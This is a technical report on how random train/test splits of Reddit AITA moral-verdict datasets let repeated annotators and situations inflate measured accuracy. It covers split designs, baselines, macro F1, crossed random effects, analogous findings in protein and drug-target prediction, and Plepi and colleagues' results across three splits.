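# Data-split leakage in moral judgement datasets: how repeated annotators and situations inflate measured accuracy

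## How moral judgement datasets are built, split and scored

A moral judgement dataset pairs descriptions of what people did with other people's verdicts on whether they did wrong. Researchers in natural language processing train models on such data to predict how people will judge a case. They test a model by hiding some verdicts during training and counting how many of those it predicts correctly. Most of these datasets hold many verdicts on each case and many from each person. If researchers choose the hidden verdicts at random, the model has usually trained on other people's verdicts on the same case and the same person's verdicts on other cases, so the score partly measures memory. On a widely used corpus from the forum site Reddit, accuracy falls from about 86% to about 67% when the test cases don't appear in the training data.

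In the rest of this report, a *situation* is the case that people judge, and the *poster* is the person who wrote it up. An *annotator* is a person who judges situations, and a *verdict* is one annotator's label for one situation.

### Verdicts as a grid

It helps to picture the data as a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each situation. A cell holds a verdict if that annotator judged that situation, and is otherwise empty. Here is an invented example with four people and four situations, in which NTA means that the poster was not in the wrong and YTA means that the poster was:

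| | Refusing household chores | Banning an ex from a Spotify account | Uninviting a friend from a wedding | Shutting the door on a salesperson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | NTA | NTA | – | NTA |
| Ben | YTA | NTA | YTA | – |
| Chloe | YTA | – | YTA | NTA |
| Dev | – | NTA | NTA | NTA |

For a long time, dataset builders collected several labels for each situation, kept the majority label and discarded the rest. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this practice with "perspectivist" work, which keeps each annotator's label because disagreement between people carries information. Aggregation leaves one label per situation, so the same situation cannot appear in both the training and the test data unless the dataset contains duplicates. Keeping the full grid of annotators and situations makes this overlap possible, so the problem has grown as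 perspectivist work has become more common.

### The Reddit corpus

The running example is r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum opened in 2013 where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, a salesman in an insurance company's uniform knocks, and the poster opens the door, says "Sorry, not interested" before the salesman can speak, and closes it. A friend thinks this was rude. All seven verdicts recorded for that post favoured the poster, but many other posts divide the forum.

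Anyone who replies directly to the post must choose a tag. The common ones are YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"), and ESH ("everyone sucks here") and NAH ("no assholes here") are also available. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021) explain in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* that the reply must also give a reason. Other users then vote the replies up or down, and the forum takes the tag of the top-rated reply as its judgement of the post. So a post is a situation, a direct reply is a comment, and the tag on the comment is a verdict. In Botzer and colleagues' data, posts averaged 381 words and comments averaged 57.

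Researchers extract the verdicts from free text with search patterns, which miss some of them. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, checked 625 comments by hand and found that their label extraction averaged 92% on the F1 score, which measures accuracy for a single label and is explained below. Some of a model's apparent errors will therefore be errors in the labels.

Lourie and colleagues collected 32,766 AITA forum posts, with 626,714 verdicts, from between November 2018 and April 2019. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) then used post titles from that collection as prompts for paid crowd workers, who wrote rules of thumb about good behaviour. The resulting dataset, Social-Chem-101, has 104,000 one-sentence situations from four sources. About 30,000 of these are forum titles with the opening "AITA for" removed. The dataset does not use the forum's verdicts.

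In *Understanding Interpersonal Conflict Types and their Impact on Perception Classification*, Welch, Plepi and colleagues (2022) collected verdicts on the posts in Social-Chem-101. They downloaded each post's title and full text, along with every comment tagged YTA or NTA, and deleted the tag words from the comments. The resulting corpus has 21,000 posts and 364,000 verdicts, of which 254,000 are NTA and 110,000 are YTA. It excludes the two in-between tags, which make up about 14% of the verdicts in Botzer and colleagues' much larger sample, so its verdicts are somewhat more clear-cut than those on the forum it came from.

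These verdicts came from 104,000 people, about three and a half each. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, wanted to model individual annotators, and a model can learn little about someone from two verdicts. They kept only people with more than five verdicts, which left about 210,000 verdicts (150,000 NTA, 60,000 YTA) by 13,000 annotators, an average of 16 each. The 91,000 people they excluded had given fewer than two verdicts each on average.

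Even after this filter, the grid of annotators and posts is nearly empty. If all 21,000 posts stayed in, it has about 273 million cells, and about one in 1,300 holds a verdict. By contrast, *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses a small, dense part of Social-Chem-101 in which 50 annotators labelled each of 400 rules of thumb. Even in a sparse grid, annotators can share posts with many others. Plepi and colleagues linked every two annotators who had commented on the same post and counted 1.3 million links, or about 200 fellow commenters per person.

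### Three prediction tasks

Papers about this forum report accuracies from about 60% to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks they set their models.

**Predicting a post's overall verdict.** The model reads a post, *p*, and predicts the community's overall verdict, *y*, without using information about individual annotators. This is written p(*y* | *p*). Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on 97,000 posts, each labelled with its top comment's verdict. It was right 62% of the time. Lourie and colleagues defined a variant in which the model predicts the share of a post's verdicts that each label receives.

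An *annotator model* estimates p(*v* | *a*, *p*), the probability that annotator *a* gives verdict *v* on post *p*. The model's input excludes the comment that *a* wrote on this post. An ID number alone carries no information about an annotator who is absent from the training data, so Plepi and colleagues also give the model each annotator's comments on other posts, *T*, and estimate p(*v* | *a*, *p*, *T*).

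**Inferring a verdict from a comment.** An *interpretation model* takes the comment, *c*, with the tag words removed, and estimates p(*v* | *a*, *p*, *c*). The simplest versions drop *a* or *p*. Botzer and colleagues' classifier used only the comment and reached 89%. They note that it classifies the commenter's judgement, not the poster's morality.

Interpreting the verdict in a comment is much easier than predicting one from a post, because a comment such as "he had no right to ask you that" almost states the verdict. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues ran both kinds of task with the same type of model and got 86% from comments and 62% from posts. Their 86% is unrelated to the 86% that annotator models reach on a random split. Preventing leakage matters most for annotator models, because they are meant to predict a judgement, and seeing other people's verdicts on the same situation makes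 that much easier.

### Four ways to split the grid

Researchers divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the *training data*. Researchers use the *validation data* to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and keep the *test data* for the final score. Welch and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

The final score is meant to predict how well the model will do in some later use. *Leakage* is information shared between the training and test data that would be missing in that use. It can occur even when no people or situations are repeated. For example, posters on the forum often edit their posts after reading the replies, and a model can pick up hints about the verdict from the edits. Lourie and colleagues therefore recovered the original text of each post from a bot that preserves it, and discarded the post when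 they could not. Their concern was reasonable, since Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues found in a sample of 5,000 posts that those containing the word "edit" were more likely than average to have received a verdict against the poster.

The remedy for repeated people and situations is to split the data differently. The next table shows four ways to split the twelve verdicts in the toy grid. Each group of four symbols follows the same order of situations as before (chores, Spotify, wedding, salesperson). A hollow circle marks a training verdict, a filled circle a test verdict, a cross a verdict the split discards, and a dot an empty cell. Validation data would follow the same rule as the test data.

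| | Random | Situation-disjoint | Annotator-disjoint | Doubly disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ○ ● · ○ | ○ ○ · ○ | ○ ○ · ○ | ○ ○ · ○ |
| Ben | ○ ○ ● · | ○ ○ ● · | ○ ○ ○ · | ○ ○ × · |
| Chloe | ○ · ○ ○ | ○ · ● ○ | ○ · ○ ○ | ○ · × ○ |
| Dev | · ○ ○ ● | · ○ ● ○ | · ● ● ● | · × ● × |

A *random split* assigns each verdict to a part of the dataset at random. Ana's verdict on the Spotify ban lands in the test data, while Ben's and Dev's verdicts on the same ban, both NTA, stay in training. A model that has memorized those two verdicts and repeats them will predict Ana's correctly without understanding the situation. Plepi and colleagues call the random split the "no disjoint" setting.

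A *situation-disjoint split* assigns each situation's whole column to either the training data or the test data. All three verdicts on the wedding go to the test data, so the model is tested on a situation for which it has no training verdicts. The training data can still include other verdicts from the same annotators, such as Dev's two other verdicts, both in the poster's favour.

An *annotator-disjoint split* puts each annotator's whole row of verdicts in either the training set or the test set. If Dev is in the test set, the model trains on none of his verdicts, but it does train on other people's verdicts about every situation he judges. Plepi and colleagues call this the "author" split, where "author" means the person who wrote a comment.

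In a *doubly disjoint split*, neither the people nor the situations in the test data occur in training. This is the strictest of the four splits, and it requires discarding some verdicts. With Dev and the wedding held out, the only usable test verdict is Dev's on the wedding. His other two verdicts concern training situations, and Ben's and Chloe's verdicts on the wedding come from training annotators, so all four are discarded. In a larger dataset with verdicts spread evenly, holding out a tenth of the annotators and a tenth of the posts leaves about 81% of the verdicts for training and 1% for testing, and discards the other 18%. In the filtered Reddit corpus, that would be roughly 2,100 test verdicts and 38,000 discarded ones.

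No choice of annotators and posts would give this corpus a doubly disjoint split without discarding verdicts. Plepi and colleagues observe that chains of shared comments connect all of its annotators and posts, so any split leaves some verdicts with the annotator on one side and the post on the other. They decided against a doubly disjoint split because the smaller dataset would itself have confounded the comparison, and instead removed one kind of overlap at a time.

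Whether an overlap between training and test data counts as leakage depends on the intended use, and researchers do not all agree on which overlaps count. For example, a tool that predicts how the next commenter will judge a post already under discussion would have access to the earlier verdicts, so training on them need not be leakage.

### Accuracy, baselines and macro F1

*Accuracy* is the share of test verdicts that the model gets right. It means little without comparison to the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of a rule that always gives the most common verdict. About 70% of the verdicts in the Reddit corpus are NTA, so a rule that always answers NTA has an accuracy of about 70%. The 62% accuracy that Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues report for posts is lower than the share of their posts decided in the poster's favour, which was about 75%.

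Researchers therefore add a score on which ignoring the rarer verdict is expensive. It starts from two quantities for each label. Of the verdicts that the model calls YTA, *precision* is the share that really are YTA. Of the verdicts that really are YTA, *recall* is the share that the model finds. The F1 score for the label is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

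F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here those for NTA and YTA. Each label counts for half, even though only 30% of the data is labelled YTA. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) notes that this gives rare labels disproportionate weight.

A rule that always answers NTA has an NTA precision of 0.70, because 70% of its answers are right, and an NTA recall of 1, because it misses no NTA verdicts. Its F1 for NTA is 2 × 0.70 × 1 / 1.70, or 0.824. Its F1 for YTA is 0, because it never answers YTA. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.412, which papers usually write as 41.2.

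A rule that guesses at random in proportion to the class shares answers NTA 70% of the time and YTA 30%. Its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares, 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. *Automating Violence Detection and Categorization from Ancient Texts* (2025) gives this formula for its random baseline. Precision and recall are both 0.70 for NTA and both 0.30 for YTA, so the F1 scores are also 0.70 and 0.30, and macro F1 is 0.50.

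| Rule, when 70% of verdicts are NTA | Accuracy | F1 for NTA | F1 for YTA | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer NTA | 70 | 82.4 | 0 | 41.2 |
| Guess NTA 70% of the time | 58 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 58.3 | 37.5 | 47.9 |

Blind guessing cannot score above 50 with two labels. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives the maximum as one divided by the number of labels, which a guesser reaches only by guessing each label in its true proportion.

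Plepi and colleagues compare their models with a majority baseline of 70% accuracy (71% on the situation-disjoint split) and a macro F1 baseline of 50%. No single rule that ignores the input achieves both. Always answering NTA gives the accuracy figure, while guessing in proportion to the label frequencies fits the macro F1 figure. A model that scores 70% accuracy and 41% macro F1 has probably learnt to predict NTA for everything. One of their annotator models scored 70.2% and 41.2% when tested on new annotators.

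A model can also score below the majority rule on accuracy but above it on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. The post classifier with 62% accuracy is 13 points below the majority rule, but its two F1 scores, 0.47 and 0.70, average about 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the majority rule on the same data. The classifier misses some of the common verdicts that the majority rule gets right, but it identifies some of the rare ones, so either measure alone is misleading.

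Readers also need to check which formula a paper means by "macro F1", because *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that two are in use. Some researchers average the labels' F1 scores, while others average precision and recall over the labels and then combine the two averages. Both formulas give 41.2 and 50 for the rules above, but they can rank real classifiers differently. Welch and colleagues average F1 over posts, so their figures are not directly comparable with scores averaged over the two labels.

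## What statistical theory predicts when people and situations repeat

Repeated situations and repeated people both give a model something to memorise, but one may help it much more than the other, depending largely on whether verdicts vary more between situations or between people. Psychologists face the same question about variation when they ask a group of people to respond to a set of words or faces, and their standard statistical model of such experiments needs little change to fit moral verdicts.

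### The parts of a verdict

Write NTA as 1 and YTA as 0. The verdict of annotator *i* on situation *j* is then a sum of five parts:

*v*ᵢⱼ = μ + *s*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *x*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall share of NTA verdicts, about 0.70 in the Reddit corpus.
- *s*ⱼ is the *situation effect*, the distance between this situation's NTA rate and the overall rate. If 95% of people would side with a poster, the effect is +0.25.
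- *a*ᵢ is the *annotator effect*, which is positive for lenient people and negative for strict ones. Someone who would answer NTA to 60% of all situations has an effect of −0.10.
- *x*ᵢⱼ is the *interaction*, this person's particular reaction to this situation. A generally lenient annotator may be severe about unwashed dishes.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is noise, such as a bad mood or a careless reading.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out this model for participants who respond to "targets", with extra terms for an experimental condition, which moral datasets don't have. They note that researchers can separate the interaction from the noise only if people respond to the same target more than once. Forum users rarely judge a post twice, so it is best to combine the two terms into one remainder.

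Each part has a variance, which measures how widely its values spread and is written σ²_S for situations, σ²_A for annotators and σ²_R for the remainder. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the verdicts. Adding the parts directly is a simplification when verdicts can only be 0 or 1, because a very lenient annotator and a very sympathetic situation could together push the predicted chance of NTA above 1. Statisticians often avoid this by adding the parts on a different scale, but the plain sum is enough to compare the splits.

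### What each split lets a model learn

Take a model that recognises people and situations but knows nothing else about them, and give it plenty of training verdicts on each. It predicts a chance of NTA for each test verdict, and its error is the average squared distance between prediction and verdict. On a random split it can learn both effects, while a disjoint split hides one or both. Each hidden effect adds its full variance to the error:

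| Split | Effects the model can learn | Lowest average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | situation and annotator | σ²_R |
| Situation-disjoint | annotator | σ²_R + σ²_S |
| Annotator-disjoint | situation | σ²_R + σ²_A |
| Doubly disjoint | neither | σ²_R + σ²_S + σ²_A |

The situation-disjoint split therefore adds σ²_S to the error, and the annotator-disjoint split adds σ²_A. The split that adds the larger variance gives the worse score.

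If a model can predict a share *r*_S of the situation variance from the text of a new situation, the loss from holding out situations is only (1 − *r*_S)σ²_S. Similarly, a new annotator's comments on other posts may let the model predict a share *r*_A of the annotator variance, which makes the loss from holding out annotators (1 − *r*_A)σ²_A. The comparison is then between these two losses. A small drop on new situations could therefore mean that people judge most situations alike or that the model predicts judgements well from the text, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

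The amount of training data matters too. An average of *n* verdicts on a situation, each from a different person, captures this share of the situation variance:

*n*σ²_S / (*n*σ²_S + σ²_A + σ²_R)

The same formula applies to annotators with σ²_A and σ²_S exchanged. In the filtered Reddit corpus, a post has about ten verdicts on average and an annotator has 16, so a training set with 70% of the data has about seven verdicts per post and eleven per annotator. If annotators and situations varied equally, a model could learn slightly more about the annotators, and holding them out would lower measured accuracy slightly more than holding out situations.

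The table also leaves out patterns of agreement between annotators, which a random split lets a model use. In the previous section's toy grid, Ben and Chloe agree on both situations they both judged. If that pattern held across many situations, Chloe's verdict on a new post would predict Ben's better than Ana's would. A model can learn such patterns, which are part of the interaction, but it can use them fully only when it has verdicts from both people and on the situation in question. Either disjoint split removes part of this help along with the main effect.

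### A predictor that only remembers

A *lookup predictor* shows how accurate a model can be through memorization alone. It records the most common verdict on each situation in the training data and predicts that verdict for every annotator at test time. It doesn't use the situation's content, so for a situation it hasn't seen, it can only predict the most common verdict overall.

Suppose that 70% of situations are sympathetic and draw 90% NTA verdicts, while the other 30% are unsympathetic and draw about 23% (exactly 7 in 30). Suppose also that every situation receives equally many verdicts and that annotators don't differ. The overall NTA rate is

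0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.233 = 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70

A lookup predictor with perfect memory answers NTA on every sympathetic situation and is right 90% of the time. On the others it answers YTA and is right about 77% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.767 = 0.63 + 0.23 = 0.86

On new situations, the predictor can only predict NTA, which is right 70% of the time. Macro F1 falls much further than accuracy, from 83.3 to 41.2, because the predictor no longer predicts YTA for any situation.

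Perfect memory would need endless verdicts on each situation. With seven, chance sometimes produces the wrong majority. The binomial distribution, which gives the odds of each possible count, puts that risk at 0.3% for a sympathetic situation and 5.6% for an unsympathetic one. A wrong majority lowers the accuracy on a sympathetic situation from 90% to 10%, and on an unsympathetic one from 77% to 23%. Averaged over all the situations, accuracy with seven training verdicts is 84.9%, only about one point below perfect memory. Even a single training verdict helps a great deal:

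| Training verdicts on each test situation | Accuracy of the lookup predictor |
|---|---|
| 0 (a new situation) | 70.0% |
| 1 | 76.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% |
| 7 | 84.9% |
| Unlimited | 86.0% |

Reducing the overlap without removing it is a weak remedy, because three earlier verdicts on each test situation give the predictor three quarters of the 16 points that perfect memory would add.

The proportions in this example are hypothetical. The resulting accuracy is close to what annotator models score on the Reddit corpus, but other proportions would fit just as well. For example, if 78% of situations drew 86% NTA and the remaining 22% drew 14%, the overall rate would again be about 70% and perfect memory would again score 86%. A model could therefore score in the mid-eighties on a random split without any moral understanding, though the arithmetic doesn't establish how a particular trained model reached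 its score.

Under the additive model, the main example has a situation variance of 0.70 × 0.20² + 0.30 × 0.467², or 0.093. The total variance is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21, so differences between situations account for 44% of it.

### When people differ more than situations

Now suppose the roles are reversed, so that annotators differ a lot and situations only a little. 70% of annotators are lenient and answer NTA 90% of the time, while 30% are strict and answer NTA about 23% of the time. Half of the situations raise everyone's chance of answering NTA by five percentage points, and half lower it by five. Annotator variance is now 0.093 and situation variance only 0.0025.

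The useful thing to memorise in this case is each person's usual verdict. A predictor that does so scores 86% with perfect memory and about 85% with seven training verdicts per person. It scores just as well on new situations, because a lenient person is still lenient there. A new annotator reduces it to answering NTA every time, which gives 70%. The order of the two disjoint splits has reversed:

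| Split | Accuracy when situations matter most | Accuracy when annotators matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86% | 86% |
| Situation-disjoint | 70% | 86% |
| Annotator-disjoint | 86% | 70% |
| Doubly disjoint | 70% | 70% |

These figures assume a model that remembers its training data perfectly and makes the best possible use of it. Both columns begin at 86%, so a random-split score cannot be used to tell which kind of repetition produced it.

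The weak situation effect does not change any figure in the right-hand column. It shifts the probability of NTA by five points, which changes the squared error slightly but never moves a lenient person below 50% or a strict person above it, so the best guess stays the same. An effect changes accuracy only when it is strong enough to change the guess. Comparing variances can therefore predict which split will have the larger squared error, but it may not determine the exact order of the accuracies.

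Memorising verdicts can even reduce accuracy. If the original lookup predictor records seven verdicts per situation in this second case and is then tested on new annotators, it scores only 65%. The true NTA rates of the situations are 75% and 65%, so any YTA majority it has recorded is due to chance in which annotators judged that situation. It would score higher by answering NTA every time. A real model that scores below the majority baseline may be failing in a similar way, by relying on patterns that don't carry over to the test data.

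### Four test conditions

The annotator and the situation behind a test verdict can each be known from training or new, which gives four conditions:

| | Known situation | New situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Known annotator** | Fill a gap in the grid: how would Ana judge a post that others have judged? | Predict a regular commenter's verdict on a post that nobody has judged |
| **New annotator** | Predict a newcomer's verdict on a post that others have judged | Predict a newcomer's verdict on a post that nobody has judged |

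A random split tests almost only the top-left condition. Even an annotator with just six verdicts, the minimum in the filtered Reddit corpus, has five besides the one being tested. If 70% of verdicts go into training, the chance that none of those five is included is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The situation-disjoint split tests the top-right condition, and the annotator-disjoint split tests the bottom-left one. Only the doubly disjoint split guarantees that every test verdict falls in the bottom-right condition.

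Biologists worked out this scheme a decade before the experiments on Reddit verdicts, because many of their predictions also concern pairs. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, studied programs that predict whether two proteins interact. Both members are proteins, so there are only three conditions: both known, one known, or neither known. Park and Marcotte tested seven prediction methods on yeast and human data and scored each condition separately.

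More than 99% of the pairs in Park and Marcotte's random test sets consisted of two known proteins. Such pairs are much less common among those that biologists might want to ask about. Humans have 21,946 protein-coding genes, which make about 241 million possible pairs. Park and Marcotte found that a large database of high-confidence interactions included both proteins for only 19.2% of these pairs, one for 49.2%, and neither for 31.6%. These shares fit a database that covers about 44% of the proteins, since 0.44 × 0.44 is roughly 0.19. Covering nearly half of the proteins therefore still leaves about four fifths of the pairs with at least one new protein.

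The scores fell sharply outside the familiar condition. Ding, Tang and Guo (2016), in *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences*, tabulate them for all seven methods. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen interacting pair above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Guessing gives 0.50. On the human data, the method with the best score on random test pairs performed as follows:

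| Training and test data | Random test pairs | Both proteins known | One known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| With the imbalance between proteins suppressed | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The bottom row helps explain the drop in the top one. Some proteins appear mostly in interacting training pairs and others mostly in non-interacting ones. A method can therefore do well on known proteins by learning which ones usually interact, much as the lookup predictor learns which situations usually draw NTA. When Park and Marcotte built a second dataset that suppresses this shortcut, the method's score on known proteins fell by 25 points, while its scores on new proteins hardly changed. This is stronger evidence for the memory explanation than the original drop, which could have occurred simply because new proteins were harder. But memory doesn't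 explain the whole gap, since another method listed by Ding and colleagues still scored 0.65 on known pairs and 0.57 on new ones after the correction, compared with 0.81 and 0.58 before it.

Pairs of drugs and the proteins they act on, called targets, resemble moral verdicts more closely, because the two members of each pair are different kinds of thing. Park and Marcotte had recommended four separate scores for such data, and Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) reported all four in *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*. They used two large sets of laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to kinases, a family of proteins, and four older datasets that record only whether a drug and a target interact.

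For the first three conditions, they divided the data into fifths by single pairs, whole drugs or whole targets, and tested on one fifth at a time. For new drugs with new targets, they divided both the rows and the columns of the grid into thirds, making nine blocks. They tested on one block, trained on the four that shared no row or column with it, and set the other four aside. The scores below are concordance indices, the percentage of cases in which the model correctly orders two pairs by binding strength. Guessing gives 50.

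| Condition | 68 drugs, 442 targets | 1,421 drugs, 156 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Both known | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| New drug, known target | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Known drug, new target | 86.1 | 66.6 |
| Both new | 67.0 | 59.2 |

With the same learning method, new drugs were harder than new targets on one dataset and easier on the other. On the first, the method's score fell by 13.5 points for new drugs and 2.2 for new targets. On the second, it fell by 5.7 and 12.7. In each dataset the harder case was the group with fewer members, which is plausible because a model that trains on few drugs has little chance to learn how drugs differ. Pahikkala and colleagues likewise note that new targets were usually easier except where drugs far outnumbered targets or the dataset was small. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because one of their older datasets has 223 drugs and only 95 targets, and new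 drugs were still somewhat harder, at 85.2 against 89.4.

The fall when both members are new is larger than the sum of the falls when only one is new. It is 21.3 points against 15.7 on one dataset, and 20.1 against 18.4 on the other. Some of that excess may come from the smaller training set, which is four blocks out of nine, or 44% of the data, compared with 80% in the other conditions. Pahikkala and colleagues warn that test sets this large can make a model look worse than it is.

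Another of their experiments removed the measure of how similar the drugs' chemical structures are, which the model normally receives. Each drug was then in effect just an ID number, and predictions for new drugs fell to chance. The model could still make reasonable predictions for known drugs on new targets, as long as it had a measure of how similar the targets were. In a moral dataset, the situation's text serves the same purpose as the chemical structure. Only the text can connect a new situation to old ones, but on a random split a model can score well while using the text merely as an ID.

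Park and Marcotte accept a random split for researchers who care only about pairs of known proteins, provided they say so. *Computational-experimental approach to drug-target interaction mapping*, a later study of kinase drugs, includes a similar use, filling gaps in a partly measured grid. It also aims to predict for new drugs, and it uses a different test design for each task.

### Situations are a sample too

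Most researchers accept that the people in a study stand for a larger population. Statisticians then call people a *random factor*, because another study would draw different people and get somewhat different results. A *fixed factor* has only the values that the study includes, such as a treatment and a placebo. Herbert Clark argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that psychologists were wrongly treating the words in their experiments as fixed. Their statistics allowed for the chance selection of people but not of words, even though the psychologists drew conclusions about language in general.

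The mistake was still common four decades later. In *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed that ignoring either source of variation can bias an analysis substantially. They proposed models with *crossed random effects* for data in which the same people respond to many of the same items, as annotators do on the forum. In these models, each response includes a person effect and an item effect, as in the additive model at the start of this section.

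DeBruine and Barr (2021), in *Understanding Mixed-Effects Models Through Data Simulation*, give a deliberately silly example. Researchers ask raters to judge the trustworthiness of faces, to find out whether people born on even-numbered days look more trustworthy. With only a few faces in each group, one group will probably look a little more trustworthy by luck. Adding raters makes the estimate of that difference more precise, so in an analysis that treats the faces as fixed, the difference will look more and more certain, even though a new set of faces may well reverse it.

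An annotator-disjoint split has the same limitation, because its situations are shared between training and test. Wolsiefer describes the equivalent limit in psychological tests of implicit attitudes. If researchers ignore the variation between stimuli, their results extend to new participants only when those participants see exactly the same stimuli.

The additive model shows how little extra verdicts can help. Suppose that *m* annotators each judge the same *n* situations, and that researchers use the average verdict to estimate the NTA rate across all situations and people. The variance of that estimate is

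σ²_A / *m* + σ²_S / *n* + σ²_R / (*m* × *n*)

As the number of annotators grows, the terms containing *m* shrink towards zero, but σ²_S / *n* stays the same because it shrinks only with more situations.

The next table compares three ways to collect 20,000 verdicts. It uses the variances from the lookup example, where situations account for 0.093, annotators for 0 and the remainder for 0.117. The typical error is the standard error of the estimated NTA rate. The last column gives the number of verdicts, each on a different, randomly chosen situation, that would produce the same standard error.

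| Situations | Verdicts on each | Typical error (percentage points) | Equivalent separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 6.8 | 45 |
| 400 | 50 | 1.5 | 878 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.7 | 4,000 |

Treating all 20,000 verdicts as independent gives an error of 0.3 points in every row, which is about 20 times too small for 20 situations. The middle row has the same shape as the dense part of Social-Chem-101, although the variances there may be quite different.

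The same limit applies to comparisons. Judd and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups of targets, with either eight or 32 targets and up to 4,096 participants. The chance rose with the number of participants but levelled off, sometimes far below certainty when targets were few or highly varied. They also cite a survey of one research field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets. They advise adding to whichever sample is smaller when participants and targets vary about equally.

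A test set drawn from a handful of situations has this weakness even when none of them appears in the training data, because those situations may be unusually easy or hard for the model. Having few situations also limits what a model can learn in training. A model trained on 20,000 verdicts about 20 situations may learn precisely how people judged each one, but it has only 20 texts from which to learn what makes people side with a poster.

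## The main experiment: one set of Reddit verdicts split three ways

Plepi and colleagues trained five annotator models on the filtered Reddit corpus under three splits: random, annotator-disjoint and situation-disjoint. Their main aim in the December 2022 paper was to find which way of describing a person to a model best predicts that person's verdicts. They treated repeated people and situations as "confounds" in that comparison.

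### What the models receive

Every model reads only the title of the post, although commenters could read the full post. A title can leave out the fact that decides the case. One post in the corpus has the title "Helping my sister take my parents cat", which sounds like theft. The post explains that the poster's mother had put a shock collar on the cat, and that the sister, who had raised it from a kitten, thought this cruel. When Plepi and colleagues used the full post in preliminary experiments, accuracy rose slightly but macro F1 fell.

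All five models use SBERT, a program from 2019, to turn the title into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. SBERT here uses DistilRoBERTa, a compressed language model also from 2019. Far stronger language models have appeared since, so the scores below are not an upper limit on what a model can predict about a new situation.

The models differ in how they represent the annotator:

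| Model | What represents the annotator | What it has for a new annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | The average embedding of the person's comments | The same average, from comments on other posts |
| Priming | A sample of the person's comments, placed before the title | The same kind of sample |
| Authorship attribution | An embedding from a second network, which learns to recognise who wrote a text | An embedding from a network that never learnt to recognise this person |
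| Graph attention network | The person's links to others who commented on the same posts | The person's links |
| Author ID | A token unique to the person | A token that the model has never trained on |

Priming changes only the input text. *Perspective Taking through Generating Responses to Conflict Situations* (Plepi, Welch and Flek, 2024) describes the sample as up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The graph attention network learns how much weight to give each of a person's links, so some fellow commenters influence the person's representation more than others. Each split needs its own version of the authorship network, because the network learns to recognise the people in that split's training data.

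Plepi and colleagues trained each annotator model for ten passes over the training data. Training and testing each of these models took about an hour on one graphics processor. They trained the authorship network for 100 passes.

### Scores on the three splits

Each cell gives accuracy, then macro F1, in percent.

| Model | Random | Annotator-disjoint | Situation-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 86.1 / 83.3 | 86.0 / 83.2 | 66.5 / 56.2 |
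| Priming | 83.9 / 80.6 | 70.2 / 41.2 | 69.6 / 52.9 |
| Authorship attribution | 85.5 / 82.4 | 85.2 / 82.3 | 68.4 / 56.1 |
| Graph attention network | 86.0 / 83.0 | 85.6 / 82.7 | 67.8 / 54.4 |
| Author ID | 85.1 / 82.1 | 84.3 / 81.1 | 66.7 / 55.0 |
| Always answer NTA | 70 / 41.2 | 70 / 41.2 | 71 / 41.5 |

Testing on new annotators lowers accuracy by less than a point for every model except Priming. Testing on new situations lowers every model's accuracy by 14 to 20 points and macro F1 by 26 to 29 points. Averaged embeddings has the highest accuracy of the five on the random split and the lowest on new situations, where all five fall below the 71% majority baseline.

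Plepi and colleagues compared the best model in each column with the runner-up using a paired permutation test. This test randomly swaps the two models' results on individual test items many times and counts how often the swaps produce a lead as large as the real one. They report p < 0.0004 on the random split, p < 0.002 for new annotators and p < 0.0002 for new situations.

These tests compare methods within a split and don't cover the drop between splits, but that drop is far too large to be chance. If a tenth of the posts went into the test data, as in Welch and colleagues' split of the larger corpus, there were about 2,100 test posts. Even if a model got either all or none of the verdicts on each post right, the random choice of test posts would give its accuracy a standard error of only about one point, or somewhat more because some posts have many more verdicts than others.

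The ranking of the methods is less secure. On the random split, the averaged-embeddings model beats the graph attention network by 0.1 points of accuracy, or about 21 verdicts in a test set of 21,000. Even allowing for rounding, a lead this small could reach p < 0.0004 only if the two models gave different answers on fewer than about 160 of those verdicts. Separately trained networks rarely agree that closely. The tables also give only one score for each model and split, so they don't show how much the scores would vary if the models were retrained.

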